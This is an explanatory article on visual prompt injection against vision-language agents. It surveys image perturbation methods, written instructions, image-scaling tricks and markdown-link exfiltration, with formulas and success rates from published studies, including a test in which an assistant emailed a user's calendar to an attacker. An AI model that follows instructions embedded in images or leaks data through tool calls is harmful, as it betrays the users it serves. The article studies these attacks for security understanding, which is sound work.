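# Images that make AI agents call external tools: how the attacks work and what they put at risk

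## How a picture can end in an API call

Visual prompt injection is an attack on AI systems that can read images and operate other software. The attacker adds content to a picture, a screenshot or the visible part of a web page, and the system acts on it as if it were an instruction from the user. Depending on what the system can access, the result may be a wrong answer, a leaked document, a deleted file or a payment the user didn't request.

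Such a system is built around a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. A VLM cannot act on the outside world by itself. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to software, called the runtime, that carries out the actions it writes, usually in a loop. The model writes each action as a tool call, which is text in a fixed syntax. The runtime detects the call and runs it as a request to a browser, a program or an API (an interface through which one program asks another to do something).

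Researchers disagree about how dangerous image attacks are. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested its own image attack and several earlier ones on the same set of models, and success rates ranged from 0% to more than 80%. Following one harmless request from start to finish helps show why these rates can differ so much.

### One receipt, step by step

Suppose a user gives an assistant a scanned receipt and asks it to file the expense. The assistant can search the user's email and write to the company's expense system. The receipt came from a shop, or from someone posing as one.

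The runtime first assembles the model's input. The system prompt comes first, with the developer's standing instructions and the list of available tools. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that the company inserts tool definitions into the system message. The user's request and the picture come next. The examples in Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide to sending images to its Claude models, put the image and the question in a single user message.

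The picture then becomes tokens, the small units in which a model takes in all its input. Claude models use one token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels. In an example from Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, an A4 page scanned at 1075 × 1520 pixels would take 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens. That is over the standard limit of 1,568, so the service shrinks the page to 924 × 1307 pixels, which takes 33 × 47 = 1,551 tokens. OpenAI also uses patches, but its *Image cost calculator* divides a 1024 × 1024 picture into 1,024 of them and counts them as 1,229 tokens. Either way, the receipt takes up about as much of the input as a thousand words of English. The model can also read the receipt's text, as OpenAI's *Images and vision* guide confirms, which is why people give it receipts.

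Now the model writes its output, one token at a time. Fu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Imprompter*, express this as a probability:

P<sub>Θ</sub>(x<sub>n+1</sub> | x<sub>1:n</sub>, v)

Here x<sub>n+1</sub> is the next token, and x<sub>1:n</sub> is all the text so far, including the system prompt and the user's request. The image v is the receipt, and Θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Everything to the right of the bar influences the next token, and nothing in the formula distinguishes instructions from material to work on.

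If all goes well, the model writes a call to the expense tool with the right amount and date. Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model never runs anything itself. It emits a structured request, and other software does the rest:

1. The application sends the model the conversation and the list of tools.
2. The model replies with one or more tool calls and stops.
3. The runtime executes them.
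4. The runtime adds the results to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

The runtime makes each call with the access the user has granted. The expense system receives a valid login and a well-formed request, and neither shows whether the request started with the user's sentence or with something printed on the receipt. Results return to the conversation, so later calls can use them. For example, the agent can search the mailbox and then send what it finds in a message.

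An image can also reach the agent without the user uploading it. OpenAI lists images as something a tool may return, so an agent that opens a web page or takes a screenshot can bring in a stranger's image partway through a task.

### What a tool call looks like

Developers have settled on several formats. The expense call might take either of the first two forms below, and the last line is a different kind of request that ends in a similar way:

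```
file_expense(amount=42.50, date="2026-11-30")

{"name": "file_expense",
 "arguments": {"amount": 42.50, "date": "2026-11-30"}}

![description](address of an image)
```

Fu and colleagues report that the open-weight models Gorilla and GLM write function-style calls like the one at the top, while Mistral's models use JSON, a common notation for structured data. Some other vendors use XML-like tags.

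The last line is markdown, the notation that chat programs use for headings, links and pictures. To display the picture, a browser has to fetch it, which sends a request to the server in the picture's address. The model writes that address and can include words from the conversation in it. A chat product that lists no tools in its settings may therefore still have a way to send data out.

The user often sees none of this. The runtime strips out the call syntax and shows the finished reply. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, notes that users typically see only the messages designated for their view, which include tool messages in some cases only. When a tool runs on Anthropic's own servers, several searches or code executions can finish before even the developer's application receives a response. Fu and colleagues gave a neat demonstration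 on Le Chat, Mistral's chat product. The model wrote a markdown image link with the user's personal details in the address, the browser fetched a single transparent pixel, and the user saw an empty reply. (The attack came in through a text prompt, but a link like that works the same way whatever made the model write it.)

The fixed syntax also makes the attack harder. A call with a misspelled function name or a malformed argument can fail, and if the model only describes the call in prose, no tool runs. Chen and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons why harmful tool calls are harder to obtain through an image than a rude remark or a wrong caption.

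### Why the model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form, and a carelessly written program runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the user's entry to the database separately from the command, so the database never interprets the entry as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent, because inside a model there is no "data" or "instruction", only a prediction of the next token. Developers can train a model to favour some parts of its input or mark other parts as untrusted, but in his view they are then imposing a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

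AI companies do train models to make the distinction. The OpenAI document ranks sources of instructions by authority, from OpenAI's fixed rules down through system messages, developers and users to default guidelines. Images, quoted text and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher-ranked source grants it. By that standard, a model should treat an order printed on a receipt as information, not as an instruction. But the ranking describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the document. The receipt is also an awkward case because it arrives inside the user's message, so the model has to treat the typed text as instructions but not the text in the image.

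In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how well models keep track of who is speaking, using text rather than images. They wrapped passages of web text in each of five labels in turn: system, user, tool output, the model's own reasoning and the model's reply. Then they trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because the words were identical under every label, the classifier could learn only from the label's effect on that activity.

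Next they applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening. It gave the passages of model reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when all labels were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was relabelled as user text, so the style of the writing had outweighed the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate also rose with confusion about roles, from 2% where the classifier found the least to 70% where it found the most.

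The same may not hold for words inside a picture. Chen and colleagues found that the VLMs they tested often read an instruction in an image correctly but carried on with the user's task. They suggest that models may get less training in following instructions that arrive as images, and so tend to treat such text as data. If so, the protection is a by-product of training and could weaken as developers train models to do more with images. It is already incomplete, since the team's own method obtained harmful tool calls from each commercial model in at least 47% of cases, compared with at most 18% for conventional written instructions.

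### Who the victim is

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full description of the problem, which they called indirect prompt injection. They pointed out that once an application fetches web pages, emails or documents, anyone who can write to those sources can also give the model instructions. Until then, most people had thought of prompt injection as something a user typed into a chatbot. The researchers compared processing untrusted material to running arbitrary code, and they demonstrated working attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat and other systems. Most of their examples used text, but they expected that attackers could also use images against models able to process them, and they built an example of a prompt hidden in an image.

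In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. The person with the receipt wants an expense filed, but a stranger wants the agent to do something else. Jailbreaking is an attack by the user, who tries to get the model to break its developer's rules, for instance by explaining how to make a drug. People often confuse the two because both can involve a strange-looking picture.

A high success rate for visual jailbreaks is little evidence that a picture of a receipt can make an agent empty a mailbox. In a jailbreak, the user has already typed the harmful request and the picture only has to weaken the model's refusal, whereas an injected instruction has to compete with a clear, legitimate request from a user who isn't the attacker. The required output is also different. As Fu and colleagues explain, an automated jailbreak typically forces an agreeable opening word or two and lets the model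 complete the rest, while an injection aimed at a tool has to produce an exact call, sometimes including details from the user's own conversation.

### Four routes through an image

An attacker with a copy of the model can compute a picture designed to trigger a particular tool call. Software calculates how small changes to each pixel would affect the chance of that call, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats. The resulting pattern is called an adversarial perturbation. It doesn't have to contain words, so a person looking at the picture, or a filter that searches it for text, may not detect anything wrong.

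An attacker can write the instruction on the picture without using any mathematics. Models read printed text well, and the attacker can make the writing small or faint, or put it where a reader would expect a caption. Chen and colleagues add a single line at the top of an otherwise normal document. A person who looked closely could read the line, but people give documents to assistants so that they don't have to read them carefully themselves.

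Some text appears only after the image shrinks. Many services shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. Anthropic does so by default, though developers can ask for an error message instead. Each pixel of the smaller copy is a weighted mixture of pixels in the original, so an attacker who works out the weights can adjust the original to look harmless at full size but show text once it shrinks. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrated this on several Google products. One of them, Vertex AI Studio, showed the user the full-size picture while the model received the small one.

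A screenshot can mislead an agent without containing any instruction, for example by showing a fake pop-up or a button with a false label. This can happen both to computer-use agents, which see only screenshots and click by coordinates, and to browser-use agents, which also receive a list of the elements on the page. For a computer-use agent, the harmful tool call is then just a click at a particular point on the screen. Chen and colleagues consider pop-up attacks consequential but narrower than the other kinds, because they steer the agent towards one element on the screen rather than through a task the attacker chose.

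### What the attacker has, and what counts as success

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, which is all most commercial models allow.

An attack transfers when it is built on one model, prompt or page and also works on another. Fu and colleagues computed text prompts on open-weight models, and the same prompts worked more than 80% of the time on the commercial products built from those models. They tested their images only on a model they ran themselves. Chen and colleagues tried images computed with other researchers' gradient-based methods, and the success rate was 0% on every model. They suggest this may be because a VLM has so many possible outputs. A classifier that sorts pictures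 into ten categories can give only ten answers, but a VLM chooses each token from its whole vocabulary, so a vocabulary of N tokens allows N<sup>L</sup> different replies of L tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, an attacker who wants a particular 30-token call needs one reply out of 10<sup>150</sup>.

Attackers may also have to guess what the user will type. An image tuned to one request about a receipt is of little use against strangers unless it also works with other requests.

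Researchers usually measure these attacks by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that meet a study's criterion for success. That criterion varies a good deal. Ye and colleagues counted an attack on an agent as successful only if the agent uploaded the secret file to a remote server. Fu and colleagues separately scored whether the tool call was correct and how accurate the stolen details were.

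The number of tries matters just as much. Chen and colleagues used an adaptive attack, in which software kept rewording the line on the image based on the target's responses until a version worked or the query budget ran out. The resulting success rate measures how often a persistent attacker eventually gets through, not the chance that one picture, sent once, will work. Without any rewording, their tool-call attack succeeded 31.7% of the time on average.

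### When a successful injection does harm

The damage an attack can do depends on the system around the model, especially whether it combines untrusted images, private data and a tool that can take actions or send data. None of these rates measures that damage.

| Situation | Untrusted image | Private data in reach | Tool that acts or sends | What an injection could cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot describes a stranger's photo | Yes | No | No | A false or slanted description |
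| An assistant reads a shop's receipt and can search the user's email, but cannot send anything | Yes | Yes | No | A false answer, which stays on the user's screen |
| An agent browses shops and can place orders, with no access to personal files | Yes | No | Yes | An unwanted purchase |
| An assistant files and emails charts that the user drew | No | Yes | Yes | Nothing through the image, though ordinary mistakes remain possible |
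| The Gemini CLI test by Trail of Bits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Calendar data sent to the attacker |

An attacker needs all three to steal data, but only the image and the tool to make unwanted purchases or delete files. The second row is also less safe than it looks, because a chat window that displays markdown images can send data out, even if nobody thinks of it as a tool. To estimate the worst case, David C suggests asking what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

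In the test in the last row, Trail of Bits used Google's command-line assistant with a connector to Zapier, a service that links apps. By default, the connector approved every tool call without asking the user to confirm. The user uploaded a harmless-looking picture and saw no preview of the smaller version that the model would receive. The assistant then emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker.

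## Experiments with full access to the model: images optimised to produce a tool call

The highest success rates for images that trigger tool calls come from researchers who ran an open-weight VLM on their own machines. With access to the weights, they could adjust an image for hours to attack that model, and several report success rates above 90%. An attacker would need the same access to match those rates.

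### What the attacker is trying to minimise

Suppose the shop's receipt is meant to make an assistant email the user's conversation to a stranger. The attacker starts by writing out the exact call in the syntax the runtime expects, and then has to make the model likely to produce it. In *Imprompter*, Fu and colleagues express the goal for images as a loss, a number that the attacker tries to make as small as possible:

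L(v) = −(1/N) Σ<sub>j</sub> log P(y<sub>j</sub> | c<sub>j</sub>, q<sub>j</sub>, v)

Here v is the picture, c<sub>j</sub> is the conversation so far, q<sub>j</sub> is the user's latest question, y<sub>j</sub> is the tool call the attacker wants in that situation, and N is the number of practice situations. The loss is the average negative log probability of the target call. It is close to zero when the model is almost certain to write the call and grows as the call becomes less likely. The target has a subscript because some calls, such as one that steals data, have to change with the conversation, although a call that deletes all email can stay the same.

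A call consists of many tokens, and its log probability is the sum of theirs:

log P(y | c, q, v) = Σ<sub>t</sub> log P(y<sub>t</sub> | c, q, v, y<sub>1</sub> … y<sub>t−1</sub>)

At each position, the software gives the model the correct beginning of the call, whatever the model would have written itself, and measures how likely the model is to produce the next correct token. This shortcut, called teacher forcing, avoids generating a full reply at every optimisation step.

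Small differences per token add up quickly. Take a 20-token call, and suppose the runtime samples tokens according to their probabilities. If each correct token has a 99% chance, the whole call comes out 0.99<sup>20</sup> of the time, or about 82%. At 90% per token the figure is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, about 12%. The losses are 0.20 and 2.11. Length hurts in the same way: at 99% per token, a 60-token call comes out whole only 55% of the time. (Some software always picks the likeliest token, and then 90% is as good as 99%.)

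### How the picture changes

Once the software has the loss, it computes the gradient for every colour value in the picture. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 such values, and one backward pass through the model covers them all. The software then moves every value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, write the standard version, projected gradient descent, in two steps:

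v′ = v − α · sign(∇<sub>v</sub>L)

v ← clip(v′, x − ε, x + ε)

The original picture is x, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount. Clipping then keeps each value within ε of the original. A second clip keeps the values between 0 and 1, the valid range for pixels.

The limit ε determines how visible the attack is. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 16/255 lets each value change by at most 16. Some researchers instead add a term to the loss that penalises large changes. *Imprompter*, by Fu and colleagues, sets no limit on the changes and only keeps the pixel values valid. It uses Adam, an optimiser that smooths the steps using running averages of past gradients.

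To make one image work with whatever the user types, the software samples a different prompt at each training step and adjusts the image to lower the loss across all of them. In *Image Hijacks*, first released in 2023, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) trained their images with instructions from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000, then tested the images, unchanged, on 1,000 instructions they had held back.

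### Why pixels are easier than words

An attacker can raise a pixel value by half a percent and use the gradient to predict the effect fairly well. An attacker who optimises text has to swap whole tokens, such as "receipt" for "invoice", and test the result, because there are no intermediate values between tokens.

The text attacks in *Imprompter* took more work than the image attacks. The gradient is only a rough guide to which replacement tokens might help at each position in the prompt, so the software picks candidates from the most promising 256, runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best. Fu and colleagues also found that starting from a row of exclamation marks, as earlier researchers had, almost never worked for tool calls. They had to start from a plain-language version of the instruction, padded with punctuation, and give extra weight to the opening characters of the call,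 neither of which was necessary for their images.

Bailey and colleagues compared text and image attacks on the same model, LLaVA with a 13-billion-parameter language model. They gave the text attack 32 tokens to optimise, the same number that this model uses for an image. The text attack never made the model put the user's input into an email call, while images succeeded 96% of the time with a limit of 32/255. The gap was much smaller for jailbreaks, at 82% for text and 90% for images with the same limit. This fits the fact that a jailbreak doesn't need an exact call.

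The size of the gap was partly due to timing, though. The text method was the best available in 2023, but an improved version in *Imprompter* later obtained correctly formed calls from three text models in roughly 80% to 90% of cases.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*. They replaced words in prompts with synonyms, added random noise to images, and found that the noise shifted the model's output probabilities more. They also offer a proof, for the first output token, that the guaranteed safe distance around an input is smaller for images than for text. Both results depend on how one compares an amount of noise with a number of synonyms, and there is no natural way to do that, though the practical point about small steps doesn't depend on the comparison.

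### The first tool calls from a picture

The first study of this exact attack was *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), by much of the team that later wrote *Imprompter*. Its target was LLaMA Adapter, an early open-weight model now mainly of historical interest. The October 2023 abstract gives deleting calendar events, leaking private conversations and booking hotels as examples of what an attacker could do. Fu and colleagues tested slightly different calls: deleting all email, sending a short email, sending a longer one with a link, booking a flight, and loading a web image whose address contained the user's words.

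The researchers wanted the user to notice nothing, so they asked the model for a normal reply followed by the call. Their loss for each question had three parts:

−log P(call | reply, question, picture) − λ<sub>r</sub> log P(reply | question, picture) + λ<sub>i</sub>‖δ‖

The first term rewards the tool call, the second rewards the answer the model would have given to the clean image, and the third penalises δ, the change to the image. The two λ values weight the second and third terms. With λ<sub>r</sub> at zero, the model began referring to the image when answering unrelated questions.

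Training one picture took eight to ten hours on a single workstation graphics card. For training, the team used 100 questions about images in general, written by GPT-4, and about 1,800 unrelated instructions from Alpaca. They then tested three pictures (a logo, an AI-generated image and a stock photo) with new questions and counted how often the model wrote the tool call exactly.

| Target call | Questions about the picture | Unrelated questions |
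|---|---|---|
| Delete all email | 90–98% | 55–78% |
| Send a short email | 92–100% | 58–69% |
| Send a longer email with a link | 0–100% | 0–56% |
| Book a flight | 0–44% | 0–9% |
| Send out the user's words in an image address | 0–10% | 0–8% |

The abstract's figure of about 98% is for simple tool calls when the user asks about the picture. The attack worked less well when the user asked about something else, and the model almost never produced exactly the right call for stealing the conversation. The paper also reports the best of three training runs for each picture. This is reasonable, since an attacker would also keep the best one, but runs that differed only in their random starting point ranged from near-perfect to complete failure.

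An inexact call can still do damage if its syntax is valid. With one of the pictures, the model wrote the longer email call in valid syntax for 86% of questions about the picture, but it got something in the address or message wrong every time. A runtime would still have sent those emails, whereas a call with invalid syntax stays in the reply for the user to see.

The researchers used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to measure how much each picture had changed. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two images and gives identical images a score of 1. Their pictures scored between 0.87 and 0.94. They treat scores of 0.9 or more as typically indistinguishable to people, but they asked their human judges about the replies, not the pictures. When they removed the penalty on image changes and took larger steps, the success rate for the flight booking rose from 20%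 to 98% on questions about the picture, but SSIM fell to 0.51.

Three computer science students judged whether the replies looked reasonable and natural. For questions about the picture, they accepted 48% of the model's ordinary replies and 37% of those produced under attack. For unrelated questions, the figures were 86% and 77%. The attack therefore lowered acceptance by around ten percentage points in both cases. The low rates for questions about the picture reflect the model's weakness as much as the attack. The students often disagreed with one another.

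A second check weakens the claim that the conversation looked normal. The researchers mixed each attacked reply with three clean ones and asked GPT-4 to pick the odd one out. It chose the attacked reply 83% of the time for questions about the picture and 69% of the time for unrelated questions, compared with 25% for guessing. The attack therefore changed the replies enough that software could often detect it when given clean replies for comparison. A user normally sees only one reply, so the attack could well go unnoticed in practice.

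### Copying the conversation into the call

In 2023, Fu and colleagues had the most difficulty producing the tool call that an attacker seeking private data would want most. For this call, the model has to write a fixed template perfectly and fill it with text that the attacker has never seen.

Bailey and colleagues trained images that made LLaVA write a tool call for an email with the user's whole input in the body. They counted an attack as successful only if the call was valid and contained the whole input. For comparison, they trained other images to make the model produce one fixed sentence. The table gives success rates on instructions not used in training.

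| Largest change to any colour value | Fixed sentence | Email containing the user's input |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 100% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% |

The attack works well with changes of up to four steps out of 255 and fails with two. At every limit in between, it is less reliable when the tool call must also leak a copy of the input. The leak works better at 4/255 than at 8/255. Any picture allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one, so the training must have missed better pictures at 8/255. These rates come from up to 12 hours of training on one data-centre processor, and an attacker who trained for longer might do better.

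They also tried changing only a square patch of the picture, as an attacker who controls one image on a web page might. A patch of 100 × 100 pixels in a fixed position, about a fifth of the picture, leaked the input 92% of the time. A 60 × 60 patch still forced the fixed sentence 95% of the time, but leaked the input only 4% of the time. When the patch could appear anywhere, the leak failed every time even at 160 × 160 pixels, half the picture, and worked only 36% of the time at 200 × 200.

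Each of these images is trained to produce a particular output. A more flexible attack would use an image that works like a written instruction, which the model applies to whatever comes up. Bailey and colleagues tried this by recording the model's output probabilities when its prompt contained a false claim (that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome), then training an image to reproduce those probabilities without the text. With no limit on changes to the image, the best one got the model to answer as if the claim were true on 85% of 20 test questions, including which river runs past the tower. The rate fell to 40% when changes were limited to 32/255, and to 10% at 16/255, the limit at which the email leak had worked 90% of the time. In this small test, giving the model a general instruction required far more visible changes to the image than triggering a single prepared call.

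The image experiments in *Imprompter* again used a web address to steal data. Fu and colleagues optimised six images to make PaliGemma, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, pick keywords out of the user's conversation and put them into an address on the attacker's server. Each image produced a correctly formed call in 82% to 88% of cases. In those calls, 73% to 86% of the words came from the conversation.

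Much of the improvement on the 0% to 10% that the team reported for a similar leak in 2023 comes from an easier test. The earlier study required an exact copy of the user's words in encoded form, while *Imprompter* counted any well-formed call and scored the stolen words separately. *Imprompter* also set no limit on how much the pictures could change, and their SSIM scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.79. When the team let a picture degrade to 0.52 in the 2023 study, the older model wrote a well-formed leak for every question about the picture and an exact one for 20%. Both papers therefore found that a picture with visible noise can produce a valid call carrying some private data. Fu and colleagues argue that visible noise matters less than it seems, because a person who sees it still can't tell what it does. They also note that the noise was hardest to spot on a picture of doughnuts with dotted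 frosting and a blurred background.

None of the image experiments in the team's two studies or in *Image Hijacks* sent real data to an attacker. The researchers checked whether the model's output matched the syntax a runtime would accept. A real product may add its own checks.

### Any sentence, and any question

Later researchers have mostly studied how completely an image can control what a VLM writes, rather than tool calls in particular. Their results still matter for agents, because the loss is calculated the same way for a tool call as for an English sentence.

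The 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues introduced the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA). When the team tried ordinary projected gradient descent on LLaVA, it failed to produce the exact sentences they wanted. They blamed the clipping step, which interrupts the smooth path that the optimiser is trying to follow. VMA removes it by writing each colour value as

lowest allowed value + σ(z) × (highest allowed value − lowest allowed value)

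where σ squeezes any number z into the range between 0 and 1. The optimiser, a version of Adam, can then change z freely, and the picture always stays within its limit.

The team tested all 500 combinations of five prompts, ten images and ten target sentences on four open-weight models: LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL. The attack's average success rate was about 90%. In related tests with limits from 4/255 to 16/255, VMA also made the models refuse harmless requests, deny that objects in a picture were there, and generate text for 10,000 tokens. None of the tests used a tool call, and the team acknowledges that longer targets are harder, which matters for calls with many arguments.

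GPT-4o scored the replies, and some of its scores should be read with caution. In one test, the image was meant to make the model write a caption when the user had asked for a category. GPT-4o classed 81% of Phi-3's replies as hijacked even when the images were unaltered, because Phi-3 often answered with a description anyway. Checking for an exact match is a much safer measure for output that a runtime has to parse.

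Wang and colleagues, a different team, used exact matches in *Attention Hijacking* and concentrated on the problem of unknown questions. They examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it writes the next one. Certain parts of the model still gave more weight to the image than to the user's words when an altered image kept working with a new question, but no longer did so when the image stopped working.

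So they added a term to the loss that enforces the pattern directly:

L<sub>AR</sub> = Σ max(0, r − A<sub>image</sub> / (A<sub>text</sub> + τ))<sup>2</sup>

A<sub>image</sub> and A<sub>text</sub> are the average attention from a token of the target sentence to each image token and each text token. The tiny number τ prevents division by zero. The sum covers all the target tokens and selected attention heads, the units of the model that compute attention. With r set to 1.5, the penalty disappears once the average image token receives 1.5 times as much attention as the average text token.

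The team tested five target sentences, from one word to 17, on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL-2.5 and DeepSeek-VL, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with changes to the image limited to 16/255. On the main dataset, the images worked 88% to 98% of the time with the question used in training, 79% to 97% when the question was reworded, and 64.5% to 95.7% with an unrelated question. VMA did about as well on the original question but never exceeded 9% on unrelated ones, and ordinary projected gradient descent reached at most 30%. In a test on InternVL, removing the attention term from the new method cut its success on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14%.

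In *Image Hijacks*, plain gradient descent produced pictures that worked on nearly every new instruction. The older methods probably scored much lower in *Attention Hijacking* because that paper trained each picture on only one question and two rewordings of it, whereas *Image Hijacks* used thousands of instructions. Even without the rewordings, the new method worked on 96% of unrelated questions in the InternVL test, so an attacker can now get a reusable picture from very little training material.

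It is less certain that this carries over to agents. The targets were ordinary sentences, and only the question changed between training and testing. An agent's input also contains a system prompt, a list of tools and perhaps pages of earlier results. The team's mathematical analysis suggests that this is a problem, because the ratio r needed to guarantee success rises with the number of text tokens relative to image tokens. A real agent's prompt may have thousands more text tokens than a short question about a photo.

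### Why nothing inside these models stopped it

AI companies train models to refuse harmful requests, but a call to delete email isn't harmful in itself, and users ask for such things every day. Fu and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that their attack doesn't break a model's safety training, because the model is supposed to use tools. The call is wrong because this user didn't want it, and the model can't detect that without information about the user's intentions.

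Safety training gave Qwen2-VL almost no protection against optimised pictures, even for the harmful requests it targets. In the VMA experiments, the model complied with 2% of a standard set of such requests when the picture was clean and with 99% when its pixel values had been changed by at most 4/255. This result is for jailbreaks, not injected tool calls.

There was little reason to expect a quick fix. Researchers had been trying to make image classifiers resist small pixel changes for years before VLMs became popular, and progress was slow. Bailey and colleagues reviewed results on a standard test that uses tiny photographs and limits the change to each pixel to 8/255 of its range. The best model's accuracy under attack rose only from 65.9% in October 2020 to 70.7% in August 2023, even though the task has just ten possible answers.

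We can't infer from these experiments how a model with secret weights would respond, because the method needs gradients from the model under attack. The pictures also depend heavily on the model they were optimised on. Bailey and colleagues had no success transferring pictures between LLaVA and another open-weight model, and the VMA paper lists poor transfer as its main limitation. The risk is more direct for companies that build assistants on open-weight models, because an attacker can download the same weights and optimise a picture against them before sending it.

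## Experiments on closed models: transferred perturbations and written instructions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models secret, so an attacker hijacking an agent built on one of them must use a less direct method. The attacker can either compute a perturbation on open-weight models and hope that it transfers, or write an instruction on the image and reword it until the model follows it.

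Transferred perturbations can change how a commercial model describes an image, but they almost never make it write an exact tool call. Written instructions have produced exact tool calls from leading models from the first half of 2026, although attacks on the two most resistant models usually took hundreds of attempts.

### Perturbations that failed to transfer

After Bailey and colleagues failed to transfer images between two open-weight models, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested transfer among more than 40 open-weight VLMs. The images were meant to produce jailbreaks, which should be easier than tool calls. Every image worked on the model it targeted, typically within 500 optimisation steps, but hardly any affected other models. Sharing a language model or a vision encoder (the part that turns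 a picture into numbers the language model can use) made no difference. An image optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight and on no others.

The team then tried easier cases by building VLMs from identical parts and giving some of them extra training data. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and useful the replies were. An image that scored about 87.5% on its target scored 40% to 60% on these similar models, compared with about 15% before optimisation. Further training of the same model also weakened the attack. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, compared with 30% with no attack. The attack transferred strongly only when the team optimised the image on eight models very similar to the target, and an outsider is unlikely to have such models for GPT or Claude.

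Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image may give the optimiser too much freedom. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels has 256<sup>786,432</sup> possible versions, or roughly 10<sup>1,900,000</sup>, while a 20-token text attack has about 10<sup>104</sup>. The optimiser can therefore find a picture that exploits quirks of the models it is attacking, without finding a weakness that other models share. This would also explain why breaking eight models took no more steps than breaking one. The team stressed that they were not ruling out transfer attacks.

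Chen and colleagues tested transfer for exact tool calls and private data, the outputs that matter for an agent. They used three gradient-based methods. ARE optimises an image on four versions of CLIP, a widely used open model that matches pictures with text. CoTTA also uses encoders of this kind and adds a faint text overlay. Both are limited to the low resolution that CLIP accepts, so the team built a third method, TransferEns. It optimises an image to produce the whole target string on three complete open-weight VLMs, at higher resolution and with no limit on how much the pixels change.

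ARE and TransferEns scored 0% on all six target models, three commercial and three open-weight. CoTTA obtained tool calls from Gemini 3.1 Pro 10% of the time and none from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The failure of TransferEns is the most informative result, because the team had optimised its images on smaller models from the same families as two of the open-weight targets, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B.

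Text attacks also transfer badly, so pixels are not the only reason that exact tool calls are hard to transfer. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), text strings computed with gradients on a small open model succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They succeeded 24% to 36% of the time on larger models from the same family as the small one.

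### Perturbations that did transfer

Other researchers report high transfer rates to commercial models, including recent ones. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) start with two pictures, such as a panda and a dog. Their software adjusts the panda until five open models represent it much as they represent the dog, without changing any pixel value by more than 16/255. It matches both the overall summary of the picture and ten clusters of local detail, giving less weight to clusters that have no good counterpart. At each step it also tries brighter, darker and tinted copies so the pattern doesn't depend on how one model handles colour.

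The team then asked commercial models to describe the altered picture in at most 25 words, and GPT-4o compared each model's answer with that model's description of the target picture. A similarity of at least 0.5 counted as success. The average success rate across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was 75%. In August 2026 the team tested newer models, and the rates were 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash and 56% to 61% on three versions of GPT-5.6. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples of similar attacks on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary browser interfaces.

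These results are compatible with the failures. Different encoders probably learn similar representations of a dog, so a perturbation that pushes five of them towards "dog" will also push a sixth that way, and any reasonable description of a dog counts as a success. A tool call with particular arguments has no visual equivalent for encoders to share. A false description can still do damage when an agent acts on it, for instance in choosing between products, but the attacker can't specify which tool the agent will call.

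Ding, Xia and colleagues designed CoTTA to get around this (*Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2026). The software pulls the altered image towards a picture of the attacker's sentence, and keeps refining that picture as it does so. In their own tests, CoTTA produced a short recommendation 74% of the time on GPT-4o, 53% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 2.5 and 7% on Claude 4.5. All but the last of these rates are far above the 0% to 10% that Chen and colleagues measured later.

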